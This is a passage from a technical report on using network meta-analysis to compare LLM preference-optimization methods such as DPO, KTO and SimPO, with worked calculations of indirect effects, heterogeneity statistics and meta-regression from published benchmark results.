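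Network meta-regression, which estimates $b$ from the data and removes its influence, is sometimes an alternative to restricting or stopping. Kwarteng (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Model Assumptions in Network Meta-Regression*, simulated 120 networks and found that standard models generally overestimated effects when they left out a modifier. Models with a separate slope for each comparison gave reliable intervals in dense networks whose effects followed the model's assumptions. Alignment networks are sparse, with only one or two papers for many comparisons, so this adjustment will rarely be possible.

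A numerical score can make reading the table less subjective. In *An empirical study on 209 networks of treatments*, Spineli (2024) scores each pair of studies on each feature. For categories, the score is 0 if the two studies match and 1 if they differ. For numerical features, it is the difference between the two studies divided by the range across all studies. The average over features is the dissimilarity of two studies, and the root mean square of these averages over all pairs is the dissimilarity of two comparisons. Spineli's general threshold for low dissimilarity is 0.13, which is based on typical values of a different statistic that measures variation in results.

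This score would be too sensitive for the table above. A single mismatch among six features gives 1/6, or 0.17, which exceeds the threshold. A 7B and an 8B model would count as a complete mismatch in size because they are the smallest and largest in the table. The same problem arises in medicine, where every network that Spineli analyzed showed likely intransitivity at the stricter thresholds. The score is more useful for finding the comparisons that differ most from the others. *Exploring the Transitivity Assumption in Network Meta‐Analysis* (Spineli, Papadimitropoulou and Kalyvas, 2025) does this by clustering the comparisons.

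Medical reviewers often skip the conceptual part of this work. Spineli and colleagues surveyed 721 network meta-analyses. Among those published after a 2015 reporting guideline, 54% evaluated transitivity with statistical methods and only 11% did so conceptually. The most common method was to test whether direct and indirect results agree, which can't be done when there is no direct result.

Stopping the comparison because the papers are too different is less of a loss in alignment research than in medicine. A medical trial that includes every treatment is usually impractical, but an alignment researcher can often run the missing method on the right checkpoint. Li's 7B SimPO run took about 5.5 GPU-hours, or $17 at the paper's price of $3 an hour. The table can therefore help plan an experiment by showing which checkpoint, data and judge would connect the most existing results.

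### One assumption or several

Statisticians disagree about how many assumptions an indirect comparison requires. Many tutorials list three: studies of the same comparison have effects similar enough to average, studies of different comparisons have similar effect modifiers, and direct and indirect results agree. Chaimani and colleagues present transitivity as a separate requirement and agreement between direct and indirect evidence as its statistical counterpart.

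Ades and colleagues derive all of this from exchangeability, which ordinary meta-analysis already assumes. Effects are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution stays the same when the studies change places, so that before seeing the results one has no reason to expect a larger effect in one study than in another. Suppose every paper had tested A, B and C. In paper $i$, the effect of C over A would equal the effect of B over A plus the effect of C over B:

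$$\delta_{i,AC} = \delta_{i,AB} + \delta_{i,BC}$$

If the effects that papers measured are exchangeable with those they didn't, averaging gives the consistency equation $d_{AC} = d_{AB} + d_{BC}$ without a further assumption. *Multilevel network meta-regression for multistate models* (2026) takes the same view, but requires relative effects to match only among studies with the same values of the effect modifiers. Li's data fit that weaker condition better, because the effects add up at each size but not across sizes.

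Effects can vary by any amount and still be exchangeable, but the assumption fails when an analyst knows something that predicts which effects will be larger. Anyone who has seen Li's results, for example, can predict whether SimPO's effect will be larger at 1.5B or 7B. Ades and colleagues accept that statistical tests can rarely verify the assumption with so few studies, so analysts have to judge it in advance from subject knowledge. In practice, Ades and colleagues would examine the same table of modifiers as Cochrane.

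The papers disagree about whether indirect evidence is observational. Chaimani and colleagues say it is and warn of confounding. Ades and colleagues reply that confounding usually means differences in factors that affect outcomes, such as the patients' age, and that randomization within each trial deals with those. Jansen and Naci take a position between the two. They argue that an imbalance in effect modifiers does confound an indirect comparison, but that an ordinary observational study must also deal with every other factor that affects outcomes. Their account fits alignment papers well, provided that both arms within each paper start from the same weights and use the same data.

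Ades and colleagues also reject the common advice to prefer direct evidence. If the direct estimates of B over A and C over A are unbiased for a given population, the indirect estimate of C over B must be too. Li's results support part of this argument. The direct comparison of SimPO with SFT at 1.5B is off by 25 points for a team with a 7B model, and a chain of good 7B experiments would be a much better guide.

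The same paper also shows that unbiased estimates can have large errors when there are few studies. Suppose a hidden feature adds one unit to the effects of both B and C over A in half of all studies. A direct comparison of B with C is unaffected, because the feature raises both equally. An indirect comparison through A, with one very large study on each side, is right half the time and off by one unit the other half. These errors average to zero over many such comparisons, but an analyst has only one. Preference methods are often compared indirectly through SFT, which corresponds to A here. When there are only one or two papers on each side, a direct comparison at the right model size and checkpoint deserves more trust.

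## Combining all comparisons in one model

A simple indirect comparison uses only two effects from the literature. Once the analyst has decided which papers belong together, network meta-analysis fits a single model to all their effects. Each estimate then draws on every relevant paper, and the estimates are always compatible with one another.

### From a triangle to a network

In the invented example from the start, B beats A by 0.50 (SE 0.10) and C beats A by 0.30 (SE 0.15), so the indirect estimate of C over B is −0.20 (SE 0.18). Suppose that a third paper now compares C with B directly and finds C ahead by 0.10, with an SE of 0.15. The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

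$$\frac{-0.20/0.0325 + 0.10/0.0225}{1/0.0325 + 1/0.0225} = -0.02, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.0325 + 1/0.0225}} = 0.12$$

The direct estimate gets 59% of the weight. The combined SE is smaller than either of the original two.

This leaves a loose end. If C is 0.02 behind B, then B can't be 0.50 ahead of A while C is only 0.30 ahead. The three measured effects don't add up, so at least some of them must move. Least squares decides how far each one moves. The analyst picks a reference method, here A, and treats the effects of the other methods over it as the unknowns, called basic parameters. Every measured effect is then a basic parameter or a difference between two of them, plus error:

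$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.50 \\ 0.30 \\ 0.10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} d_{AB} \\ d_{AC} \end{pmatrix} + \text{error}$$

The weighted least squares solution is 0.45 for $d_{AB}$ (SE 0.09) and 0.42 for $d_{AC}$ (SE 0.12). Their difference gives the same −0.02 for C over B. Adding the new paper lowered the estimate of B's lead over A and raised the estimate of C's, even though the paper never tested A.

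The same algebra works for a network of any size. Stack the measured effects in a vector $y$, write the rows of zeros, ones and minus ones as a matrix $X$, and let $V$ be the covariance matrix of the errors. With $W = V^{-1}$,

$$\hat d = (X^\top W X)^{-1} X^\top W y, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\hat d) = (X^\top W X)^{-1}$$

Ten methods form 45 pairs, but the model needs only nine basic parameters. The choice of reference method doesn't affect the results. A paper with $m$ arms contributes $m-1$ effects, since the other pairs follow by subtraction. The covariances between those effects go into the paper's block of $V$.

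### The network as a graph

Analysts usually draw the methods as points and join two points if some study compared them. Davies and Galla (2022) illustrate this in *Network Meta-Analysis*, an introduction to the technique for physicists, with 50 trials of nine heart attack treatments. The thickness of each line shows how many trials made that comparison. They note that such a drawing loses information about trials with more than two arms, but this hardly matters in their data because 48 of the 50 trials have two arms.

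This matters a lot for alignment papers. Meng and colleagues tested ten methods including SFT, so one of their checkpoints produces 45 lines, one for each pair of methods, and a reader could mistake a single team's experiment for a large body of studies. Davies and Galla also show a drawing with separate points for treatments and trials, where a line means that the trial included the treatment. The same checkpoint would then be one point with ten lines, which is a fairer picture.

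The graph can also be used for calculation, because variances in a network meta-analysis combine like electrical resistances, and precision (one divided by the variance) behaves like conductance. In the triangle, the route from B to C through A has a resistance of 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325, and the direct route has 0.0225. In parallel, their combined resistance is 0.0133, whose square root is the SE of 0.12. For a multi-arm paper with independent arms, if $w_j$ is the precision of arm $j$, the conductance between arms $j$ and $k$ is $w_j w_k$ divided by the sum of the $w$'s for all arms in the paper.

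If no chain of comparisons connects two methods, the data contain no information about the difference between them. Suppose some papers compare only reinforcement learning methods, while the rest compare only preference methods with SFT. Adding the same constant to the effect of every reinforcement learning method would leave every measured difference unchanged, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well and $X^\top W X$ has no inverse. More papers of either sort won't fix this, but one experiment that includes a method from each side will, as will an older method that both groups of papers tested.

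### The Bayesian version

The least squares solution above assumes that the effect of one method over another is the same in every paper. A random-effects model lets each paper have its own true effects, scattered around the network's averages with a between-study standard deviation $\tau$. For paper $i$, with measured effects $y_i$,

$$y_i \sim N(\delta_i, V_i), \qquad \delta_i \sim N(X_i d, \Sigma_i)$$

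The usual choice for $\Sigma_i$ has $\tau^2$ on the diagonal and $\tau^2/2$ elsewhere, so the difference between any two methods has the same variance across studies. A Bayesian analysis adds prior distributions for $d$ and $\tau$, then uses simulation to find which values are plausible given the priors and the data.

A wide prior on the effects rarely changes the results much, but the prior on $\tau$ can matter a great deal when there are few papers. Three papers give very little information about how much effects vary, and their estimate of $\tau$ can easily be zero by chance. Least squares with that estimate would then treat the effects as identical across papers. A Bayesian model averages over all plausible values of $\tau$, which usually gives wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty. For log odds ratios, one reasonable prior is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.5,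 which puts 95% of the probability below about 1. The results will depend on this choice when there are so few papers, so the analyst should try other priors.

The Bayesian version can also replace the normal approximation with a binomial model of wins and losses. That helps when win rates are very low, as with an SFT model that wins about 16 times in 500.

Several programs do all this. In R, a free statistical language, netmeta fits the least squares version, and multinma and gemtc fit Bayesian ones. Stata has a set of commands called network, and MetaInsight runs in a web browser. Preparing the effects and covariances is the hard part for alignment papers, because programs written for trials tend to take counts of patients as input.

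### A small network from real papers

A network of four methods is small enough to solve by hand. The example below demonstrates how network meta-analysis works, but it uses only three papers, which are far too few to draw conclusions about SFT, DPO, KTO and SimPO.

One of the papers is by Meng and colleagues, and another is by Yuan and colleagues, who introduced HyPO. In the third, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight preference methods within one training setup. All three teams began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model (Llama 3 for the first two, Llama 3.1 for the third), fine-tuned it on the UltraChat conversations, and then trained it on preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

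We use the win rate on Arena-Hard as the outcome because all three teams turned off random sampling for that benchmark and two of them report 95% intervals. The Meng and Yuan teams name the same judge and opponent, which are the benchmark's standard ones, and we assume for the fit that the Gorbatovski team used them too. Each cell gives the win rate in percent, followed by its log odds.

| Method | Meng and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
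|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3 (−3.38) | not reported | 2.6 (−3.62) |
| DPO | 15.9 (−1.67) | 23.0 (−1.21) | 19.0 (−1.45) |
| KTO | 12.5 (−1.95) | 18.4 (−1.49) | not tested |
| SimPO | 23.4 (−1.19) | 30.1 (−0.84) | 21.5 (−1.30) |

The network excludes some other candidates. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with DPO and SimPO, but only starting from released chat models. Wu and colleagues' paper on RePO does the same. Its scores for all four methods on Llama-3-Instruct and Mistral-Instruct also appear in *AlphaDPO* (2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, so a network of chat models should include those scores only once.

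For Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, the RePO paper's DPO scores match those of Meng and colleagues, but *AlphaDPO* reports a length-controlled win rate of 51.9% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2. With that DPO score, SimPO's lead over DPO in the RePO paper would be 0.15 in log odds instead of 0.30.

### Standard errors for the example

The intervals that Meng and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues report imply standard errors of 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, only 39% to 62% of what the yes-or-no formula gives for 500 prompts. Graded preferences made a much smaller difference on AlpacaEval 2, so the reported intervals may be too narrow. Yuan and colleagues report no intervals for this benchmark, so the fit imputes a standard error of 1 point for each of their scores. It also imputes a seed standard deviation of 0.10 in log odds, the upper end of the range suggested earlier, for every model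 trained on preferences.

After these additions, every arm has a standard error between 0.11 and 0.13 on the log-odds scale. The hand calculation uses 0.12 for all of them and treats the arms as independent. Software would use the separate values, which would change the estimates slightly. Shared prompts would make the true standard errors smaller, but the estimates would not change if every pair of arms had the same correlation.

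### Solving the equations

Equal variances make the algebra simple. Write $s^2$ for the variance of an arm. By the conductance rule above, a paper with $m$ arms puts a conductance of $1/(m s^2)$ between each pair of its methods. In units of $1/s^2$, Meng and colleagues therefore contribute 1/4 to all six pairs, and each of the other papers contributes 1/3 to its three pairs. The totals are:

| Pair | Conductance |
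|---|---|
| SFT and DPO | 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 |
| SFT and KTO | 1/4 = 3/12 |
| SFT and SimPO | 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 |
| DPO and KTO | 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 |
| DPO and SimPO | 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/12 |
| KTO and SimPO | 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 |

Let $D$, $K$ and $S$ be the effects of DPO, KTO and SimPO over SFT. Each method supplies one equation. On the left, the method's own effect is multiplied by the sum of its conductances, and the other effects are subtracted in proportion to the conductances that link them to it. For the right side, take the method's log odds in each paper, subtract that paper's average over its arms, and add up the results. For DPO this gives 0.378 − 0.028 + 0.673 = 1.023. Multiplying everything by 12 removes the fractions:

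$$\begin{aligned} 25D - 7K - 11S &= 12.27 \\ -7D + 17K - 7S &= -2.54 \\ -11D - 7K + 25S &= 24.28 \end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $36(S - D) = 12.01$, so SimPO is 0.334 ahead of DPO. Adding the first and third gives $14(D + S - K) = 36.55$, so $K = D + S - 2.611$. Putting that into the second equation gives $D + S = 4.185$. The solution is

$$D = 1.926, \qquad K = 1.574, \qquad S = 2.259$$

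Substituting these values back into the left sides gives 12.28, −2.54 and 24.27, which match the right sides up to rounding.

The standard errors come from inverting the matrix of coefficients:

| Effect (log odds ratio) | Estimate | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 1.93 | 0.11 | 1.70 to 2.15 |
| KTO over SFT | 1.57 | 0.13 | 1.32 to 1.83 |
| SimPO over SFT | 2.26 | 0.11 | 2.04 to 2.48 |
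| KTO over DPO | −0.35 | 0.11 | −0.57 to −0.13 |
| SimPO over DPO | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.14 to 0.53 |
| SimPO over KTO | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.46 to 0.91 |

Given these effects, an SFT model that wins 3% of the time on Arena-Hard would win about 13% of the time after KTO, 17% after DPO and 23% after SimPO.

### Where each estimate comes from

All three papers tested both SimPO and DPO, and their estimates of SimPO's lead are 0.48, 0.37 and 0.15. The model's fitted lead is 0.33, the equally weighted average of the three.

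KTO over SFT is more interesting, because only Meng and colleagues tested both. Think of a unit of current flowing through the network from SFT to KTO. Given the conductances above, 30% of it takes the direct line, 35% goes through DPO and 35% through SimPO. The estimate is the average over these three routes, weighted by their shares of the current:

$$0.30 \times 1.43 + 0.35 \times 1.69 + 0.35 \times 1.57 = 1.57$$

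The direct result for KTO is 1.43. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't test KTO, but their results raise its estimate in the combined model because they found a larger gain from SFT to DPO than Meng and colleagues did (2.17 compared with 1.71).

KTO was 0.28 behind DPO in both papers that compared them directly, but the network estimate puts it 0.35 behind. The calculation is correct, and the gap widens because the third paper raises the estimate for DPO relative to SFT by more than it raises the estimate for KTO, whose only direct link to SFT is in Meng and colleagues' results. Whether to believe the extra 0.07 depends on whether KTO would also have gained more over SFT in Gorbatovski and colleagues' setup, as transitivity assumes. A team that only cares about KTO and DPO could reasonably use −0.28, since the two direct comparisons agree.

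The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because they leave out variation in effects between papers. If $\tau$ were 0.2, the estimates in this example would stay the same, but every standard error would grow by 55%, and the interval for SimPO over DPO would run from 0.04 to 0.63.

The papers are also not fully independent. Yuan and colleagues say they used some of the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues released, but don't list which. Leaving their paper out gives 1.94 for DPO, 1.53 for KTO and 2.26 for SimPO, all relative to SFT, so the overlap makes little difference to these three estimates. KTO's standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.15.

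### Keeping absolute scores out of relative effects

The model above is contrast-based, which means that it learns about methods only from differences within papers. An arm-based model works with each arm's absolute score. The names are a little confusing, because they also describe two ways of storing data, and one can fit a contrast-based model to a table of win rates, as the example just did. What matters is how the model treats the general level of scores in each paper:

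$$\text{log odds of method } k \text{ in paper } i = \mu_i + d_k + \text{error}$$

A contrast-based model fits each $\mu_i$ without constraint, so high scores throughout a paper provide no evidence about its methods. An arm-based model typically assumes that the $\mu_i$ come from a common distribution, so it attributes a high score partly to an easy setup and partly to a good method. The narrower the distribution, the more the model attributes to the method.

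When the distribution has zero width, an arm-based model averages each method's scores across papers, which brings back the bias described earlier. In the example, Yuan and colleagues' scores are 6 to 7 points higher than Meng and colleagues' for all three methods that both tested. Yuan and colleagues report no SFT score on this benchmark, so including their results raises the averages for the preference methods but not for SFT. KTO's lead over SFT becomes 1.78, compared with 1.57 in the network and 1.43 in the only paper that measured it.

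Arm-based models predict absolute scores, and they can produce an estimate even when the network is disconnected, but that estimate rests entirely on comparing scores between papers. A safer way to predict an absolute score is to estimate the relative effects first, then add them to the score of one's own starting model, as in the win rates calculated from a 3% baseline.

### Linking benchmarks through models

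Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve a problem that looks similar. Few benchmarks cover the whole range from old, weak models to new, strong ones, so Ho and colleagues connect different benchmarks through models that took several of them. Their model gives each AI model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

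Here too, a connected network gives a common scale to things that nobody has compared directly. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, test 2 links the two sets of results.

This approach needs the absolute scores that a network meta-analysis of methods discards. It assumes that a model's capability is the same across benchmarks, and it estimates how capable each finished model is. Llama-3-8B trained with DPO would be one model with one $C_m$, which would combine the contributions of pretraining, SFT and DPO. To isolate DPO's contribution, one would still need the score of the same checkpoint without DPO, and subtracting the two capabilities would give the within-study effect again.

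The two approaches could still be useful together. On Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues' DPO model gains 1.21 over SFT on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.71 on Arena-Hard, both in log odds. If enough models had scores on both benchmarks, a slope for each benchmark might convert effects on one into effects on the other, so that one network could include papers that report different benchmarks. This would work only if the ratio between gains on the two benchmarks were similar across methods, and the DPO and SimPO results cast doubt on that. SimPO's lead over DPO on the same checkpoint is twice as large on Arena-Hard as on AlpacaEval 2 (0.48 compared with 0.24), while DPO's lead over SFT is 1.4 times as large.

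## Measuring and explaining variation between papers

The standard errors in the four-method network rest on the assumption that SimPO's lead over DPO has one true value, which every paper estimates with some noise. But the true lead probably differs between papers that use different checkpoints and data. The analyst therefore has to estimate how much the true effects vary, work out what the variation means for someone choosing a method and, if there are enough papers, explain it.

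### One true effect or several

A fixed-effect model attributes all differences between studies to chance and weights each study by $1/\text{SE}^2$. A random-effects model, in which true effects vary between studies with standard deviation $\tau$, weights each study by $1/(\text{SE}^2 + \tau^2)$. When $\tau$ is large compared with the standard errors, the weights become almost equal, because even a very precise study estimates the effect in only one setting.

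The Cochrane handbook's chapter on ordinary meta-analysis gives no universal rule for choosing between fixed-effect and random-effects models, but it says the choice should not be based on a significance test. Reviewers often choose badly. For example, *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 medical reviews that had not used a random-effects model and found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26 of them.

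*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compares SimPO with DPO on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and its results show how much the choice matters. The standard errors below include only the chance variation from sampling the 1,319 test problems and treat the two methods' scores as independent.

| Model size | SimPO minus DPO, in points | SE | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −7.89 | 1.8 | −0.38 |
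| 1.5B | −10.41 | 1.9 | −0.42 |
| 3B | −7.54 | 1.2 | −0.82 |
| 7B | 1.97 | 1.4 | 0.15 |

A fixed-effect analysis puts SimPO 5.3 points behind, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 6.8 points. None of the four measured effects lies inside that interval.

### Q, I-squared and tau

The Q statistic tests whether chance alone could produce such a spread. With $y_i$ for the effect in study $i$, $\bar y$ for the fixed-effect average and $k$ for the number of studies,

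$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(y_i - \bar y)^2}{\text{SE}_i^2}, \qquad I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q}$$

If all four true effects were the same, Q would average 3. Here it is 39.8. $I^2$ estimates the share of the variation that chance does not explain, and it comes to 92%. (When Q is below $k-1$, analysts set $I^2$ to zero.)

$I^2$ depends on the size of the tests as well as the amount of heterogeneity, although people often read it as a measure of heterogeneity alone. If the same four effects had come from tests with a tenth as many problems, Q would be 4.0 and $I^2$ would be 25%, even though the effects would be just as far apart.

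The between-study standard deviation $\tau$ is more useful because it is in the same units as the effect. A simple estimate subtracts the average squared standard error of the four effects, 2.6, from their variance, 29.6, and takes the square root, which gives 5.2 points. SimPO's three runs at 1.5B suggest that seed noise has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and allowing that much for every run lowers $\tau$ to 4.6 points and $I^2$ to 70%.

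Neither figure is precise. Even if the effects follow a normal distribution, with only four of them the standard deviation could be anywhere from 3 to 20 points. In the four-method network, by contrast, SimPO's three leads over DPO (0.48, 0.37 and 0.15 in log odds) give a Q of 2.0, which is what chance alone would produce on average. The estimate of $\tau$ is therefore zero, but a $\tau$ of 0.2 could easily go undetected with only three papers.

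### The average effect and the next one

With $\tau$ above 5 points and standard errors below 2, the random-effects weights for the four model sizes are nearly equal, so a plain average will do. The mean is −6.0 and the standard deviation is 5.4, which slightly overstates $\tau$ because it includes some sampling error. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of four gives a standard error of 2.7 for the mean. A standard deviation estimated from only four model sizes is very uncertain, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, and the interval for the average effect is about −15 to +3.

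That interval describes the average over settings like these. A team about to train one model needs the range of plausible effects in a new setting, which is the prediction interval. With $M$ for the mean and $t_{k-1}$ for the multiplier, Cochrane gives the formula

$$M \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}(M)^2}$$

With $\tau$ = 5.4, the prediction interval runs from about −25 to +13. More studies would narrow the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval would remain at least about four times $\tau$ wide.

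In log odds, the mean is −0.37, with a confidence interval from −1.01 to 0.27 and a prediction interval from −1.79 to 1.06. If a team's DPO model solved half of the problems, SimPO could solve from 14% to 74% of them. Switching from points to log odds also changes which result looks worst for SimPO. Its deficit on the 3B model is the smallest of the three in points but the largest in log odds, because SimPO's 6.9% is less than half of DPO's 14.4%.

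These intervals illustrate the calculation and shouldn't be used as forecasts. The formula assumes that the studies, including the next one, are independent draws from the same population. The four sizes of one model family aren't independent, because they share a codebase, a source of training data and a set of test problems, and they aren't a random sample, because Li chose them. Cochrane also recommends prediction intervals only with a reasonable number of studies, such as five or more, because with fewer the intervals can be far too wide or far too narrow.

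A medical case shows the problem with looking only at the average. In 1993 a meta-analysis found that magnesium helped patients after a heart attack. A very large trial, ISIS-4, then found no benefit, and leading experts called the earlier analysis misleading. Ades and colleagues note that the earlier trials had a $\tau$ of 0.58 in log odds, so effects three times larger or smaller than the typical one were to be expected. ISIS-4's result differed significantly from the pooled average but fell well within the prediction interval.

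### Why a network usually has one tau

A network has many comparisons, and each could have its own $\tau$. Most analysts use a single value for all of them, and the Cochrane chapter by Chaimani and colleagues gives three reasons. A shared value lets analysts use information about heterogeneity from other comparisons when a comparison has only one or two studies, makes the estimate of $\tau$ more precise, and makes the model easier to fit. The first reason is decisive for alignment methods, because a single paper on a comparison contains no information about how the effect varies between papers.

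The drawback is that heterogeneity in one comparison widens the intervals for the others. In the chapter's example of treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding, the network estimate comparing hysterectomy with an older surgical technique was no more precise than the direct estimate, because results varied more across the whole network than among the trials of that comparison.

The same thing could happen with preference methods. Across the four checkpoints of Meng and colleagues, the effects on AlpacaEval 2 of DPO over SFT and of SimPO over SFT both have a standard deviation of 0.29 in log odds. For SimPO over DPO it is 0.11, no more than sampling error would produce. A checkpoint that responds strongly to one preference method seems to respond strongly to the other. The usual model assumes that the two true effects over SFT have a correlation of one half, but the observed effects have a correlation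 of about 0.9. With a single $\tau$, the model's estimate of uncertainty would probably be too large for SimPO against DPO and too small for either method against SFT.

One remedy is to allow two standard deviations, one for comparisons with SFT and another for comparisons between preference methods. The effects among any three methods have to add up within every study, so the standard deviation for one comparison can't exceed the sum of those for the other two.

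*Identifying Conditions Favouring Multiplicative Heterogeneity Models in Network Meta-Analysis* (2026) considers another alternative, which drops the constant $\tau$ and multiplies every study's variance by the same factor. The motivation is evidence that small studies tend to be more heterogeneous than large ones. There is less reason to expect this in alignment papers, since most that use AlpacaEval 2 run the same 805 prompts. Their standard errors are therefore similar, so the two models would give similar results anyway. Even for the GSM8K effects, whose standard errors differ more, the multiplicative model gives a mean of −5.3 with a standard error of 2.7, close to the plain average.

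### Why few studies make heterogeneity worse

Heterogeneity can make an estimate badly wrong even when every assumption of the method holds. The hidden feature described earlier adds one unit to the effects of B and C over A in half of all studies. The average effect of B over A is 1.5, but each very large study finds either 1 or 2. Ades and colleagues calculate how quickly the resulting error shrinks as more studies are added.

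The middle column below gives their figures for the expected absolute error. The last column extends the calculation to an indirect comparison of C with B, with that many studies on each side.

| Studies per comparison | B over A, direct | C over B, through A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

A direct comparison of B with C does not have this error, so direct and indirect estimates can disagree even when the true averages are consistent.

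Llama-3-Base behaves like this hidden feature, because it adds about 0.55 in log odds to the advantage of both DPO and SimPO over SFT. If half of all papers used such a checkpoint and nobody had recorded which ones did, an indirect comparison based on one paper testing SimPO against SFT and another testing DPO against SFT would have an expected error of about 0.28. That equals SimPO's average lead over DPO in the direct results.

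Medical networks also tend to have few studies per comparison. Ades and colleagues cite a study of 201 networks in which 92% had only one study for at least one comparison, and the median was 1.3 studies per direct comparison. In another collection, of 93 Cochrane networks, the median was one. Ades and colleagues conclude that analysts should do everything they can to reduce heterogeneity, instead of averaging over it and reporting a larger $\tau$.

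### Explanations to try before a regression

Some variation disappears when the analyst measures the outcome differently, and Cochrane lists reconsidering the effect measure among the possible responses to heterogeneity. The GSM8K example is a striking case. The effects above come from strict scoring, but Li also reports lenient scores for the original runs at three sizes:

| SimPO minus DPO, in points | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Standard deviation |
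|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | −7.7 | −9.6 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Lenient scoring | −6.8 | −2.4 | −4.0 | 2.2 |

With lenient scoring, Q is 2.7, compared with an average of 2 from chance alone. SimPO trails DPO at all three sizes, and the gap varies between sizes no more than one would expect from chance in the selection of test problems. Most of the variation that the prediction interval described therefore seems to come from how the models format their answers.

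Differences in the treatment can also look like differences between settings. Ades and colleagues advise analysts to treat different doses of a drug as different treatments, and preference methods have hyperparameters that work much like doses. SimPO's loss multiplies the gap between two answers' average log probabilities by a weight $\beta$ and compares the result with a target margin $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues tried only 2.0 and 2.5 for $\beta$, and their chosen values reach the target when the gap is between 0.12 and 0.8 per token. Li's configuration lists 0.1 for $\beta$ and 0.5 for $\gamma$, so the gap would have to reach 5 per token. A model would hardly ever achieve that, so the margin has a quite different effect in the two papers. It is unclear whether this explains SimPO's poor results at small sizes, but it is a good reason to put the two versions in separate nodes or at least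 to test the result without one of them.

Model size can't be the whole explanation for differences between papers either. Meng and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, though they had trained them on general preference data rather than mathematics. All four checkpoints have 7 or 8 billion parameters, yet SimPO's effect relative to DPO was 0.5 points on Mistral-Base, −5.1 on Mistral-Instruct, −7.1 on Llama-3-Base and 0.9 on Llama-3-Instruct, a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance in the selection of test problems and seed noise of 2 points per run would produce a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so these results don't prove that the checkpoint matters. They do suggest that a single 2-point difference at 7B is weak evidence of a reversal. Meng and colleagues suspected that mismatched chat templates (the markup around each message) might have contributed to their models'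 losses on GSM8K, which would again be a measurement problem.

### Regressing effects on features of the papers

Meta-regression treats each study's effect as the outcome and a feature of the study as the predictor:

$$y_i = d + b\,(x_i - x^*) + u_i + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ might be the logarithm of model size, or 1 if the model was trained on its own answers and 0 otherwise. The slope $b$ measures how the effect changes with the feature, $u_i$ is the remaining heterogeneity and $e_i$ is sampling error. The expected effect when $x_i = x^*$ is $d$. The *Supplementary Material for “Illustrating the Assumptions of Meta-Regression in Treatment Networks”* explains that subtracting the average of the feature makes $d$ the expected effect in an average study. A team with a 7B model can instead set $x^*$ to the value for 7B, which makes $d$ the expected effect at that size. In a network, each basic parameter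 has a slope, which can be separate or shared between similar methods.

Fitting this line to the four strict GSM8K effects with equal weights gives a slope of 2.5 points in SimPO's favor for each doubling of model size. The 95% interval runs from −4.6 to 9.5, so the data are also compatible with SimPO performing relatively worse as models grow.

Cochrane advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and asks for about ten per feature. Even that is too few if the feature is unevenly spread across studies. Sun and colleagues found that the better data source depended on the checkpoint. To capture this, a regression would need terms for data source, checkpoint strength and their interaction, which would require about thirty papers by the same rule.

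Features also tend to change together. In Meng and colleagues' main experiments, the source of the preference data changed with the type of checkpoint, so no regression on those four results could separate the two effects. In the GSM8K example, the prompt had no worked examples for the 0.5B model but eight for the 1.5B and 7B models, and only the 7B models used LoRA in the main comparison. A regression slope on model size would combine the effects of all these differences with the effect of size. The protocol should therefore limit any regression to one or two features.

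### Trends across papers and trends within them

A trend across papers may not hold within each paper. Suppose one paper finds a method ahead by 4 points on a 1B model and by 2 points on a 3B model, while a later paper finds it ahead by 8 points at 7B and by 6 at 13B. In both papers, the method's lead shrinks as the model grows. But if each paper reports only its average, the lead seems to grow with model size, from 3 points to 7. The later paper's larger leads might be due to better preference labels.

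This error is called aggregation bias or the ecological fallacy. Cochrane warns that the trend across studies can be the opposite of the trend within each study, and considers differences observed within studies more reliable. A paper that reports several model sizes trained with the same data and settings is therefore better evidence about the effect of size than several papers that each report one. The extraction sheet should have a separate row for each checkpoint, even when the paper emphasizes an average.

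The same bias affects features of prompts. A method can gain more on benchmarks whose prompts are harder on average without gaining more on the harder prompts within a benchmark. Checking for a difference within a benchmark requires results for individual prompts or groups of prompts.

### Combining raw and summary results

Analysts will usually have prompt-level results from a few papers and only a win rate from the rest. Multilevel network meta-regression can use both. *Multilevel network meta-regression for general likelihoods* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2024) describes a general version for medical trials, where some trials share individual patient records and others publish only summaries. Applying the method to prompts is this report's proposal.

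The method starts with a model of individual outcomes. With a prompt in the place of a patient, the log odds that method $k$ wins on a prompt with feature $x$ in paper $j$ are

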